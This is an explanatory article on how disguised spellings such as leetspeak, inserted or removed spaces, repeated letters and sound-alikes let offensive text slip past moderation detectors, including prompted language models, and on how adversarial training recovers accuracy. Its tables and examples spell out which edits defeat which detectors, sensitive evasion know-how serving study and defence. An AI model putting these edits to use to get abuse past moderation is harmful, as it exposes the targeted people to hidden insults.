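# Cloaked Offensive Language: How Disguised Text Defeats Detectors and How to Test for It

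## Detectors and the edits that evade them

Cloaked offensive language is abusive text altered so that people still understand it but automatic moderation misses it. The alteration may be a digit in place of a letter, a space inside a word, a character from another alphabet, a word that sounds like the intended one, or an emoji. For example, a program that searches for the word "idiot" will miss "You are an 1d10t", even though a person recognizes the insult at once.

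An offensive-language detector ("detector" for short) takes a text and returns a label or a score for how offensive, hateful or toxic it is. Social networks, news sites and online games use detectors because they receive far more text than human moderators can read. "Offensive", "hateful" and "toxic" mean different things, so any figure for how well a detector works depends on which of them its builders had in mind.

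### Offensive, hateful, toxic

Offensive language is the widest of these categories. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) labelled 14,100 English tweets and counted any profanity, insult or threat as offensive, whether veiled or direct and with or without a target. Under this definition, swearing about a bad day is offensive language. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) define hate speech more narrowly, as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members.

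Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the people who labelled the training data had looser instructions, which let them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone, while the public definition requires both.

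Text is often offensive or toxic without being hate speech. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a crowd-sourced list of hate words and paid workers to label them. By majority vote, the workers labeled 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as merely offensive. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common curse word to the sentence "You are great", which raised Perspective's toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82. The edited sentence is not hate speech, though people may disagree about whether it is toxic.

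Datasets that share the label "hate" also define it differently. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) compare four of them in *To Jev or Not?*. Dynamic excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. MHS covers hostility towards anyone over an innate characteristic, so of these two, an insult to men as men counts as hate only under the MHS definition. For a third dataset, HateXplain, they had to substitute Davidson's definition. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) counted 47 different labels across 69 datasets.

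Detectors therefore perform poorly on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one dataset at a time. On held-out text from the same dataset, it achieved a macro F1 score (explained below; 1 is perfect) of 0.80 to 0.82. When trained on MHS and tested on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 constructed test sentences, it scored 0.273. Differing definitions can't account for the whole drop, because the source of the texts and the annotators changed too. The result still matters for studies of evasion, because a detector that misses a disguised insult may have missed the plain one too. Only a comparison of the two shows whether the disguise had any effect.

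### From word lists to language models

The oldest kind of detector is a word list, which flags any text that contains one of its entries. Lists take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they ignore context (hence the 5% above), and changing a single character can break an exact match.

N-gram models replace the yes-or-no lookup with weights. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters. The model counts the n-grams in a text and adds up weights it learned from labelled examples. Davidson and colleagues' classifier, which used runs of one to three words, reached an overall F1 of 0.90, but it caught only 61% of the hate speech, and only 44% of its hate speech flags were correct. Character models have an advantage with misspelt insults, which still share some character runs with the correct spelling.

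The next detectors were neural networks that turn each word into a list of numbers and combine these lists in order. On the tweets of Zampieri and colleagues, a linear model over single words reached a macro F1 of 0.69 and a convolutional network reached 0.80. Such networks have a fixed vocabulary and treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" entry. Gröndahl and colleagues discovered the consequences by accident when one of their networks seemed unusually good at recognising that offensive tweets were not hateful, passing 89% of them. Over 40% of the words in an average sentence were unknown to the network, and its training had tied the unknown entry to harmless text, which helps anyone trying to hide an insult.

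Fine-tuned transformers, such as BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, are given general training on large amounts of text and then trained on one labeled dataset. They process text as pieces of words, so an odd spelling becomes a string of unfamiliar fragments.

Prompted large language models (LLMs) need no labelled training data. An operator writes an instruction, perhaps with a definition of hate speech, and the model returns a label. They now do very well on clean test sentences. Paschalides and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.976 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck, and Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that four other current models scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. But GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.682 on MHS, a set of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and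 Twitter. Models with high overall scores can also do worse on some target groups. Hy4 Preview, one of Wang and Song's models, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and nine of the 32 statements about women that it missed had altered spelling.

LLMs cost more, too. Paschalides and colleagues paid $1.177 per thousand texts for GPT-6 Sol and $0.033 for Jev, a hosted model that only picks from a fixed set of answers. Jev came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, that traffic would cost nearly $590,000 a day, so a large platform has good reason to keep a cheaper detector, at least as a first pass.

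### One comment, from text to action

Suppose someone posts "You are an idiot" on a news site. Software splits the comment into tokens, the units a model reads, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. The detector converts the tokens to numbers and computes a score, say 0.90. The site compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes comment software whose default threshold for Perspective's score is 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the writer sees a warning and may revise it. The revision is published if it scores below 0.8 and held for a moderator if it still scores above. The New York Times instead used the score to rank comments for its moderators, according to Jigsaw, and the gaming platform FACEIT used it to issue warnings and bans.

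An evasive edit can leave a comment looking offensive as long as it lowers the score below the threshold, for example from 0.90 to 0.79 when the threshold is 0.80. Thresholds are also less reliable than they look. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective's scores reflect the model's confidence on an artificial mix of half toxic and half harmless text, and that researchers chose cut-offs such as 0.7 study by study, often without reporting them. An edit that succeeds at one site can fail at another that uses the same detector with a lower threshold.

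Jigsaw reported that in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after receiving a warning about it. But a determined abuser also learns from this feedback whether a disguise worked.

### What counts as cloaking

A cloaking perturbation is an edit that changes a detector's decision from offensive to not offensive while people still recognise the offence. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) likewise describes text that humans can still understand but that evades machine classifiers.

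Each condition needs its own check. Scrambling every letter of an insult will get it past most detectors, but this doesn't count as evasion because nobody can read the result. Only human readers can judge whether a disguised insult is still readable. The other condition depends on the particular detector and its threshold. For example, "1d10t" is cloaked from a word list that contains only "idiot", and stops being cloaked once the operator adds the new spelling.

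Accidental typos can meet both conditions. They differ from cloaking in intention, which the text rarely reveals, and a detector has to cope with both. Accidental typos can fall anywhere in a sentence, while someone hiding an insult alters the insulting words, so good accuracy on accidental typos is weak evidence that a detector can resist deliberate ones.

Implicit abuse involves no edit. "There are doormats with more going on upstairs than you" insults its reader in correctly spelt, harmless words. *SMARTER* (2025) collects dataset definitions that describe implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages people over a protected characteristic. Normalisation, which converts disguised text back to standard form, doesn't help detect such sentences because they are already in standard form.

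People also use coded spelling in text that isn't abusive. They write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" so that a filter won't suppress an ordinary conversation about the subject, and a detector that treats odd spelling as a sign of abuse will flag these conversations.

### What an attacker can see

Studies of evasion differ in how much access they give the attacker. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which characters most affect the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit text and see the result, which may be a score, a label, or just whether the post appears. An attacker who cannot query the target often enough may practise on a surrogate classifier, another detector that is open to queries, hoping that edits that fool it will also fool the target.

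Gröndahl and colleagues assumed an adversary who controls the text completely, must preserve its meaning and has no access to the detector's parameters. For one attack, they also assumed the adversary knew something about the training data. These conditions are close to those of an ordinary commenter. Results from white-box attacks, which use the detector's parameters, are closer to a worst case, but a plausible one now that anyone can download several of the detectors in current use.

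### Counting the misses

Given 100 comments, 40 offensive and 60 harmless, a detector might flag 30 of the offensive ones and 6 of the harmless ones. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 30 out of 36. Recall is the share of offensive comments that it flags, here 30 out of 40. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of this score and the F1 for the harmless class, which is calculated in the same way.

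When the same kind of edit is applied to all 100 comments, the detector misses 18 of the 30 offensive comments it caught before and happens to catch 2 of the 10 it missed. It also flags 3 harmless comments that it used to pass and passes 1 that it used to flag.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments caught, of 40 | 30 | 14 |
| Harmless comments flagged, of 60 | 6 | 8 |
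| Precision | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| F1, offensive class | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| F1, harmless class | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Macro F1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The attack success rate is the share of edited offensive comments that the detector misses, here 26 out of 40, or 65%. But the detector had already missed 8 of those 26 before anyone edited them. Many studies would count only comments that the detector originally caught, which gives 18 out of 30, or 60%. Both calculations are defensible, so a percentage is of little use without its denominator. The flip rate is the share of all decisions that change in either direction, here 18 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 24 out of 100, or 24%.

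Recall fell by more than half in this example, but macro F1 fell by only about a quarter because it also includes the score on harmless comments, which kept the average up. The same effect appears in real results. The convolutional network of Zampieri and colleagues missed 37% of the offensive tweets despite a respectable macro F1 of 0.80.

Recall alone can make a detector that flags too much look good. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model that Paschalides and colleagues tested, labelled almost every comment in MHS as hate. Its recall was 0.999, but its macro F1 was 0.220, lower than the 0.431 a detector would score by flagging nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, caught 94% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but only 49% of its flags were correct. Paschalides and colleagues chose macro F1 because the share of hateful text ranged from 24% in one dataset to 69% in another, and a measure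 that weights both classes equally is harder to inflate by favouring the larger one.

### From bulletin boards to the end of Perspective

Disguised spelling is older than the web. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols that resemble them, began on the dial-up bulletin boards of the 1980s, and by one account users developed it to get past the operators' word filters. In China, word-list censorship led people to use homophone substitution, which replaces a word or character with one that sounds the same or nearly the same. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) called this whole group of techniques "cloaking" in *ToxiCloakCN*, a Chinese test set of sound-alike and emoji edits.

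Much of the research in between tested attacks on Perspective or used it as a benchmark, but the service is closing. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users who have to migrate. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Its stated reasons for the closure are that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has dropped.

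This is a loss for the study of evasion. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or examine Perspective, and have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. But an archive can't score a newly edited sentence, so from January nobody will be able to rerun an old evasion test against the original target. Exact repetition was already doubtful because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

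Several alternatives to Perspective remain. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint with thirteen fixed categories, but its model name always points to the latest version, so its results can drift in the same way. Detoxify is open-source and covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that take the moderation policy as a written prompt. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users losing access to Perspective are advised to switch to a general-purpose LLM. For new research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with clear version numbers, which a later team can rerun on the same edited sentences.

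## Why a small edit changes the score

A person reading "idiiot" corrects it almost without noticing. A detector first has to look up each piece of the text, and an evasive edit makes that lookup fail or return the wrong entry. How much this hurts detection depends largely on the size of the pieces.

### Whole words

A word list matches only exact spellings, so one that contains only "idiot" misses "idiiot". Xiao and colleagues tested a list of Chinese swearwords on sentences in which sound-alikes had replaced 30% of the characters, and its score dropped from 0.300 to 0.003. A drop is expected, but the paper labels the 0.003 a macro F1, which it can't be. Half of the test sentences are harmless, so a list that flagged nothing would still have a macro F1 of 0.33.

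A word-level model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same unknown-word token, so "Idiiot", a misspelt compliment and a rare surname all become "<unk>", as the token is written in Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization algorithms*. The network that classified most offensive tweets as not hateful had learned to associate this token with harmless text. If the hateful posts in its training data had been full of odd spellings instead, misspelling an insult could have raised the score. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding a space inside a known word usually produces two unknown tokens, and that a comment without any spaces becomes a single unknown token, which is then all the model has to classify.

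Some odd spellings are already in the vocabulary, though. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of "teh", which is likely to have its own entry if the vocabulary came from web text. A popular disguise can lose its effect in the same way.

### Runs of characters

A character n-gram model keeps part of its evidence after an edit. With runs of three characters, or trigrams:

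| Spelling | Trigrams | Shared with "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| idiot | idi, dio, iot | all three |
| idiiot | idi, dii, iio, iot | idi, iot |
| id.iot | id., d.i, .io, iot | iot |

The edit removes some character runs from the text, so their weights no longer count toward the total. The new runs it creates, such as "iio", add almost nothing because they were rare or absent in training.

Counting how many character runs survive an edit makes the model look more robust than it is, because short runs are weak evidence of an insult. "Idi" also occurs in "idiom", "dio" in "radio" and "iot" in "riot". Longer runs are more distinctive. The two character models that Gröndahl and colleagues tested used runs of one to five characters, and "idiot" contains 14 different runs of these lengths. "Idiiot" keeps ten of them and "id.iot" keeps eight, but both lose every run of four or five characters, including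 the word itself.

Spaces count as characters too. Inserting them left both models' scores unchanged, but deleting them all clearly hurt the scores. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that deletion destroys the character sequences that mark where words begin and end. They didn't test this directly, but models they trained on text without spaces did almost as well as the originals. So word boundaries seem to carry little that a model can't learn from elsewhere, and deleting them does harm because the model has learned to rely on them.

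### Parts of words

Most current language models use subword tokenisers, which keep common words whole and split rarer ones. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) learns an ordered list of merges, such as "h" with "u", and applies them in the same order to new text. WordPiece, which BERT uses, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. Unigram tokenisation gives each piece a probability based on its frequency and picks the split whose pieces' probabilities have the highest product.

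Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* and Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* illustrate these rules with tiny vocabularies built from the words "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs". Typing one extra letter in "hugs" gives these results:

| Tokeniser | "hugs" | "huugs" |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | hug + s | hu + u + gs |
| BPE, with the same merges | hu + gs | hu + u + gs |
| Unigram | hug + s | hu + ugs |

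In "huugs", WordPiece stops at "hu" because no vocabulary entry begins with "huu". In the unigram vocabulary, "hu" accounts for 15 of 210 counted pieces and "ugs" for 5, so the split hu + ugs has a probability of 15/210 × 5/210, or about 0.0017. The split hu + u + gs has a probability of about 0.0003.

All three tokenisers return valid pieces without an error, but WordPiece and unigram no longer produce "hug", the piece that carried most of the meaning. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, WordPiece turns the entire word into the unknown token, while BPE loses only that character. Some tokenisers avoid this problem by including all 256 byte values, which can be combined to represent any character.

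Real tokenisers break up misspelled words in similar ways. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows BERT's tokeniser splitting "natuee", a typo for "nature", into nat + ue + e. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found that "inspird" became ins + pi + rd, while "robustnesss" became robust + ness + s, which leaves the original word nearly intact. They think this is why inserted letters did the least harm of the typos they tried. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), an extra "s" splits "assembly" into "ass" and "sembly". A model has had little training on "sembly" because it is so rare, and "ass" could make a harmless word look rude.

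Character- and byte-level models avoid these splits because "idiiot" differs from "idiot" by only one extra unit. However, their sequences are longer and each unit means little by itself, so the network has to combine more units to represent a word. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers and gave them simple questions with typos and other everyday variations. The byte-level model was much more robust than the standard subword models. It was also trained on less text, about 100 GB against 471 GB for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens. The model with TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser that looks ahead and revises its splits, also did well, so small units aren't the only way to get this robustness.

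### How much fragmentation explains

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) write in *Baszta*, a report on a Polish safety classifier, that spacing, look-alike letters and leetspeak "defeat subword tokenization". This is a common explanation, but they didn't test it separately from other causes. Their results suggest that it also matters whether the classifier was trained on the edit. Look-alike letters and leetspeak, which were included in training, flipped 5.5% and 7.1% of its decisions, while repeated letters, which they don't list among the trained edits, flipped 14.6%. All three edits can break words up, though some may have changed the text more than others.

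Altering a word changes both its letters and how the tokeniser splits it, so a proper test has to change one without the other. Kumar and colleagues replaced BERT's tokeniser with whole words or six-character runs, and scores fell further. But this is weak evidence about the effect of splitting, because they hadn't retrained BERT from scratch on the new units. Even on clean text, its sentence-similarity score dropped from 0.89 to 0.69 and 0.73 with the two replacements.

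*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a much cleaner test, keeping every letter and changing only how the text was split into tokens. On 20 benchmarks, three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters retained 93%, 88% and 73% of their performance with random splits, and 91%, 79% and 62% with text split into single characters. The stronger models lost less. None of the benchmarks covered offensive language, and the results may not carry over to other languages, as the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) indicates. Still, fragmentation appears to be a real but fairly small cause of failure in capable models. If one disguised word makes such a model miss an insult, the changed letters are probably much of the reason.

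Some splits make a word much harder for a model to recognise than others. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared a model's internal state after a split word with its state after the same word in one piece. The similarity was 0.91 for po + or but only 0.48 for err + or. After advance + d, the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word. In its second layer, Llama 2 7B passes a signal from the first piece to the last, then combines the signal with the last piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied this signal from a successful run into a failed one with the same last piece, the failed run moved on average 53% of the way towards the other word, which is causal evidence of the signal's role. They found the same two steps in twelve models, but only for correctly spelt words that also exist as single tokens, so applying the finding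 to disguised insults is an extrapolation.

Rebuilding may also fail for ordinary words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that 23% of words split into several tokens never became readable as whole words from the model's state at their last token.

Wrong fragments may mislead a model as well as hide a word. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which misspellings hurt BERT more than adding or removing whole words did. If a misspelling only hid the word, it should do about as much harm as deleting that word, assuming that both kinds of noise affect equally important words. The extra harm suggests that the fragments mislead the model, as Kumar and colleagues argue for "nat".

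### The rest of the sentence

Hiding one word works so often because detectors rely heavily on particular words. Górski and colleagues found that a linear model that used words and character sequences reached a macro F1 of 0.868 on text like its training data, compared with 0.911 for their fine-tuned transformer.

Other words in a message can keep its score high after an edit hides an insult. Suppose a linear model starts at −2, adds 3 for "idiot" and 2.5 for "stupid", and turns the total *x* into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). "You are an idiot" scores 0.73, which falls to 0.12 if the edit hides "idiot" completely. "You are a stupid idiot" scores 0.97 and falls to 0.62 after the same edit, which is still above a threshold of 0.5.

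Sun and colleagues tested how the position of typos affects BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews. One typo in the word that most influenced the prediction cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while ten typos in the least influential words cut it only to 83.9%. Human readers were less likely to notice typos in influential words. Given three seconds per sentence, with up to five typos in each, they spotted typos in about 41 of 100 sentences when the typos were in uninfluential words such as "it", but in only 19 when the typos were in influential ones.

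It is less clear how a transformer uses the surrounding words to repair a typo. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies a component of Gemma 2 9B that seems to draw on related words elsewhere in the text. In one model, disabling the "typo neurons" gave a score of 0.46 on misspelt input, compared with 0.61 after disabling random neurons. But the score on clean input was also lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.91, so these neurons are not specific to typos.

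Hiding a single word should change the score more in a short text, because the text contains fewer other words. Half of the tweets in the datasets of Gröndahl and colleagues have no more than about 20 words, while the median Wikipedia comment has 42. But when Kumar and colleagues instead changed 10% of the characters in both training and test text, F1 fell more on full film reviews (from 0.93 to 0.62) than on shorter review excerpts (from 0.89 to 0.70). The two datasets differ in more than length, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but length probably protects a detector only when the abuser edits just a few words.

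Adding friendly words to an abusive paragraph can also lower its score, even though one insult is enough to make it abusive. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that classifiers respond to how much of a text is hateful, when they should respond to whether it contains any hateful material.

### The same edit in another sentence

Zheng and colleagues explain that BPE tokens don't cross spaces, so the same word between spaces gets the same tokens in every sentence. If "idiiot" is split badly in one sentence, it is split badly in all of them. Word lists and word-level models also treat the same spelling the same way each time. Punctuation can change the tokens, though. In another example from *LiteToken*, a full stop directly before "assembly" changes the split to ".as" and "sembly".

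Busigin and Pinter built a probe that predicts, from activity in a model's early layers, whether the model will successfully rebuild a split word. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.94 for isolated words and 0.91 for new words in natural sentences, so the surrounding sentence has little influence on the word in those layers. The probe gets worse in later layers as context comes in. Damage to a word should therefore carry over well from one sentence to another, but a change in the detector's decision may not, because each sentence provides different context for recovering the word. The claim about decisions is a prediction that these experiments didn't test on detectors.

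Some edits chosen to fool one model also affect others. Sun and colleagues chose typos for their effect on BERT, then tested them on two recurrent networks with different ways of processing words. One typo per sentence lowered the networks' accuracy from about 85% to between 79% and 80%, a much smaller drop than BERT's. The typos probably affected all three models because they depend on the same important words.

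### Cleaning before tokenisation

Many systems clean the text first. All the models that Gröndahl and colleagues reproduced convert text to lower case and remove punctuation. If the software deletes the full stop in "id.iot", it restores "idiot". If it replaces the full stop with a space, a word-level model treats the result, "id iot", as two words. Deletion can also make a disguised word harder to recognise. "Idi*t" becomes "idit", with no sign that a letter is missing, and removing digits reduces "1d10t" to "dt".

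These outcomes follow from the rules, so no experiment is needed to establish them. Two teams that clean their text differently can get opposite results when they test the same network on the same edit.

### Recovering the word and judging the sentence

An LLM can fail to recover the disguised word, or recover it and still misjudge the sentence. Xiao and colleagues compared explanations of a few cases from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of two Chinese-speaking annotators. GPT-4o labelled one sentence offensive and pointed to the disguised insult, but couldn't explain what the insult meant. Another sentence used the name of a chocolate egg as a slur for overweight women. GPT-4o quoted it with the one altered character corrected, then interpreted it as a humorous remark about toys. It had undone the disguise but didn't recognize the slur, so it would probably have missed the undisguised version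 too.

An accuracy score counts the first case as a success and the second as a miss on disguised text. Both counts are misleading. A handful of examples can't show how common either problem is, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its label.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in LLM performance mainly to next-word prediction, saying that the edits disrupt the chain of probabilities the models rely on. This is conjecture, and one of their own results suggests it isn't the full explanation. On sound-alike edits, a BERT-based classifier that generates no text lost 0.043 in macro F1, about as much as LLaMA-3-8B, which lost 0.040 with an English prompt. On emoji edits, however, the classifier lost only 0.010, less than any of the LLMs, so part of that drop may be specific to LLMs.

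Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing the idea. They gave models text split into single characters. Models with only general pretraining produced misspellings of their own, such as "haviin", apparently imitating what looked like errors in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models answered fluently. Odd input can therefore disrupt next-word prediction, but mostly in models without instruction tuning, which are poor candidates for a prompted detector. A direct test would take disguised words that a model can spell out correctly, measure how improbable each edit makes the words that follow, and check whether that improbability predicts the model's labeling errors.

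## Misspellings, leetspeak and spacing

The simplest disguises need only an ordinary keyboard. A writer can swap, repeat or drop letters, replace letters with digits, put punctuation or spaces inside a word, or run all the words together. In tests, the effect of these edits has ranged from none to disabling a detector completely. Much of that variation comes from test design, especially how many words the researchers altered and how they chose them.

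### What the edits cost a reader

| Edit | Example | Effort for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Two inner letters swapped | idoit | Little |
| Letter repeated | idiiot | Almost none |
| One letter missing | idot | Little |
| Inner vowels missing | idt | A lot, in a word this short |
| Punctuation inside the word | id.iot | Little, but it looks deliberate |
| Digits for letters | 1d10t | Little |
| Word split in two | idi ot | Little |
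| All spaces removed | Youareanidiot | Some, more in a long comment |

Swapped letters have been studied the most. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, summarise eye-tracking studies in which readers still recognised words as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Scrambling can turn one word into another, as with "form" and "from", but Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for such collisions in the British National Corpus and argues that English has relatively few. Short insults have few letters to scramble. For example, "idiot" has only three inner letters.

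Gröndahl and colleagues built their typo generator on this research. The generator swaps two inner letters, usually near the middle, and skips words of fewer than four letters. They also cite an experiment in which people read leetspeak easily. Their claims about spacing rest only on their own judgement. They say that splitting words makes text slightly harder to read and that removing every space makes it noticeably harder, though readers can still recover the message.

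The number of altered words also affects readability. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (Aggarwal and Zesch, 2022) prints a threatening sentence with asterisks in place of vowels, first in two words and then in almost all of them. The first version is easy to read but the second is hard to work out, so someone who wants an insult to hurt has good reason to alter only a word or two.

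Few teams have checked whether readers still understand the texts they edited. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, showed samples to their classmates, who agreed unanimously that the hateful meaning had survived. Most other teams asked no readers. They showed that an edit got past a detector and relied on common sense to assume that the target would have understood it.

### Nine phrases in 2017

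The best-known test, and one of the smallest, is reported in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). On February 24, 2017, the researchers tested nine phrases on Perspective's demonstration page, all taken from the page's own examples of comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. They altered the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding dots or spaces. The toxicity score of a comment that ended "you're an idiot" fell from 84% to 20% when the last word became "idiiot". The average score for the nine phrases fell from 85% to 14%.

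The attacker that Hosseini and colleagues describe keeps trying edits until the score drops, and their table lists only successes, so it is not a systematic sample. It shows that a patient person could beat Perspective in early 2017, but not how often misspellings in general got through. Other results in the paper suggest that this happened less often than the table implies. Perspective was "somewhat robust" when the researchers altered toxic words at random, and it gave most misspelt or random words a score of 34%.

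They also noticed that an edit that lowered one phrase's score was likely to lower the scores of other phrases, as one would expect if the tokeniser splits a given spelling the same way each time.

Perspective also gave false alarms when the same nine phrases were negated. With "not" added, so that the comment meant someone was *not* an idiot, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective seemed to respond to the insulting word even when the sentence negated it, which would explain both the false alarms and why it was easy to evade.

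Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences but did not test them. They thought adversarial training could help but could not practically cover every variant of every word. A spell checker would catch many edits but might raise more false alarms. A site could also temporarily block users after several failed attempts, which would hinder the trial and error that the attack depends on.

### Seven models and six edits

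Gröndahl and colleagues used whole test sets instead of hand-picked phrases. They rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers and applied six automatic edits to the hateful texts in each test set. Two detectors used character runs and were trained on Wikipedia comments. The other five used whole words and were trained on tweets. Three of these were CNN+GRU networks, which pick out short word patterns and then process them in order. One was an LSTM, another network that processes words in order, and the last was a logistic regression, a linear model like the one described earlier.

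The last two edits left the hateful text unchanged and added 10 to 50 random words at the end. These words came either from a list of common English words or from the harmless texts in the detector's training data. The table gives the F1 score on the hate class.

| Detector and training data | Unedited | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Harmless-class words added |
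|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Character neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, hateful vs all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
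| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Word logistic regression, three classes of tweets | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Every word-based detector scored zero or nearly zero when spaces were removed, because a whole comment became one unknown word. Leetspeak lowered their scores almost as much. The character models' scores fell much less with misspellings and did not fall at all with inserted spaces.

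Training data mattered about as much as design. The three CNN+GRU networks share an architecture, but inserted spaces lowered one network's score from 0.76 to 0.43 and another's from 0.69 to 0.08. Gröndahl and colleagues' table also shows that, of the two networks trained on racist and sexist tweets, the CNN+GRU did better than the LSTM on added words but worse on typos (0.27 against 0.40) and leetspeak (0.09 against 0.19). This contradicts their statement that the CNN+GRU resisted all the attacks better.

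Adding words leaves the offensive language undisguised, but it lowered the character models' scores to between 0.47 and 0.50, below their scores under any misspelling. The word-based logistic regression's score barely changed. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its three classes, because most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive. Common English words don't make a text look offensive, so adding them did little to move a text out of the hate class.

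### How much the defences recovered

Gröndahl and colleagues' main defence was adversarial training. For each type of edit, they added an edited copy of every text, hateful or not, to the training set, then tested the retrained detector on the same type of edit.

| Detector and training data | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Harmless-class words added |
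|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Character neural network, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, hateful vs all other tweets | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
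| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Word logistic regression, three classes of tweets | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Leetspeak shows the largest recovery. The CNN+GRU trained on racist and sexist tweets fell from 0.76 to 0.09 and came back to 0.77. But the leetspeak program always made the same substitutions, so each word had exactly one disguised form, which the detector could learn as a new word. Typos and splits can change the same word in many ways. A word of *n* letters can be split in *n* − 1 places, and the training set can't contain every combination, so the word models remained 0.06 to 0.10 below their original scores when spaces were inserted. The method did not help the word models when spaces were removed, since it only taught them entire comments as single words.

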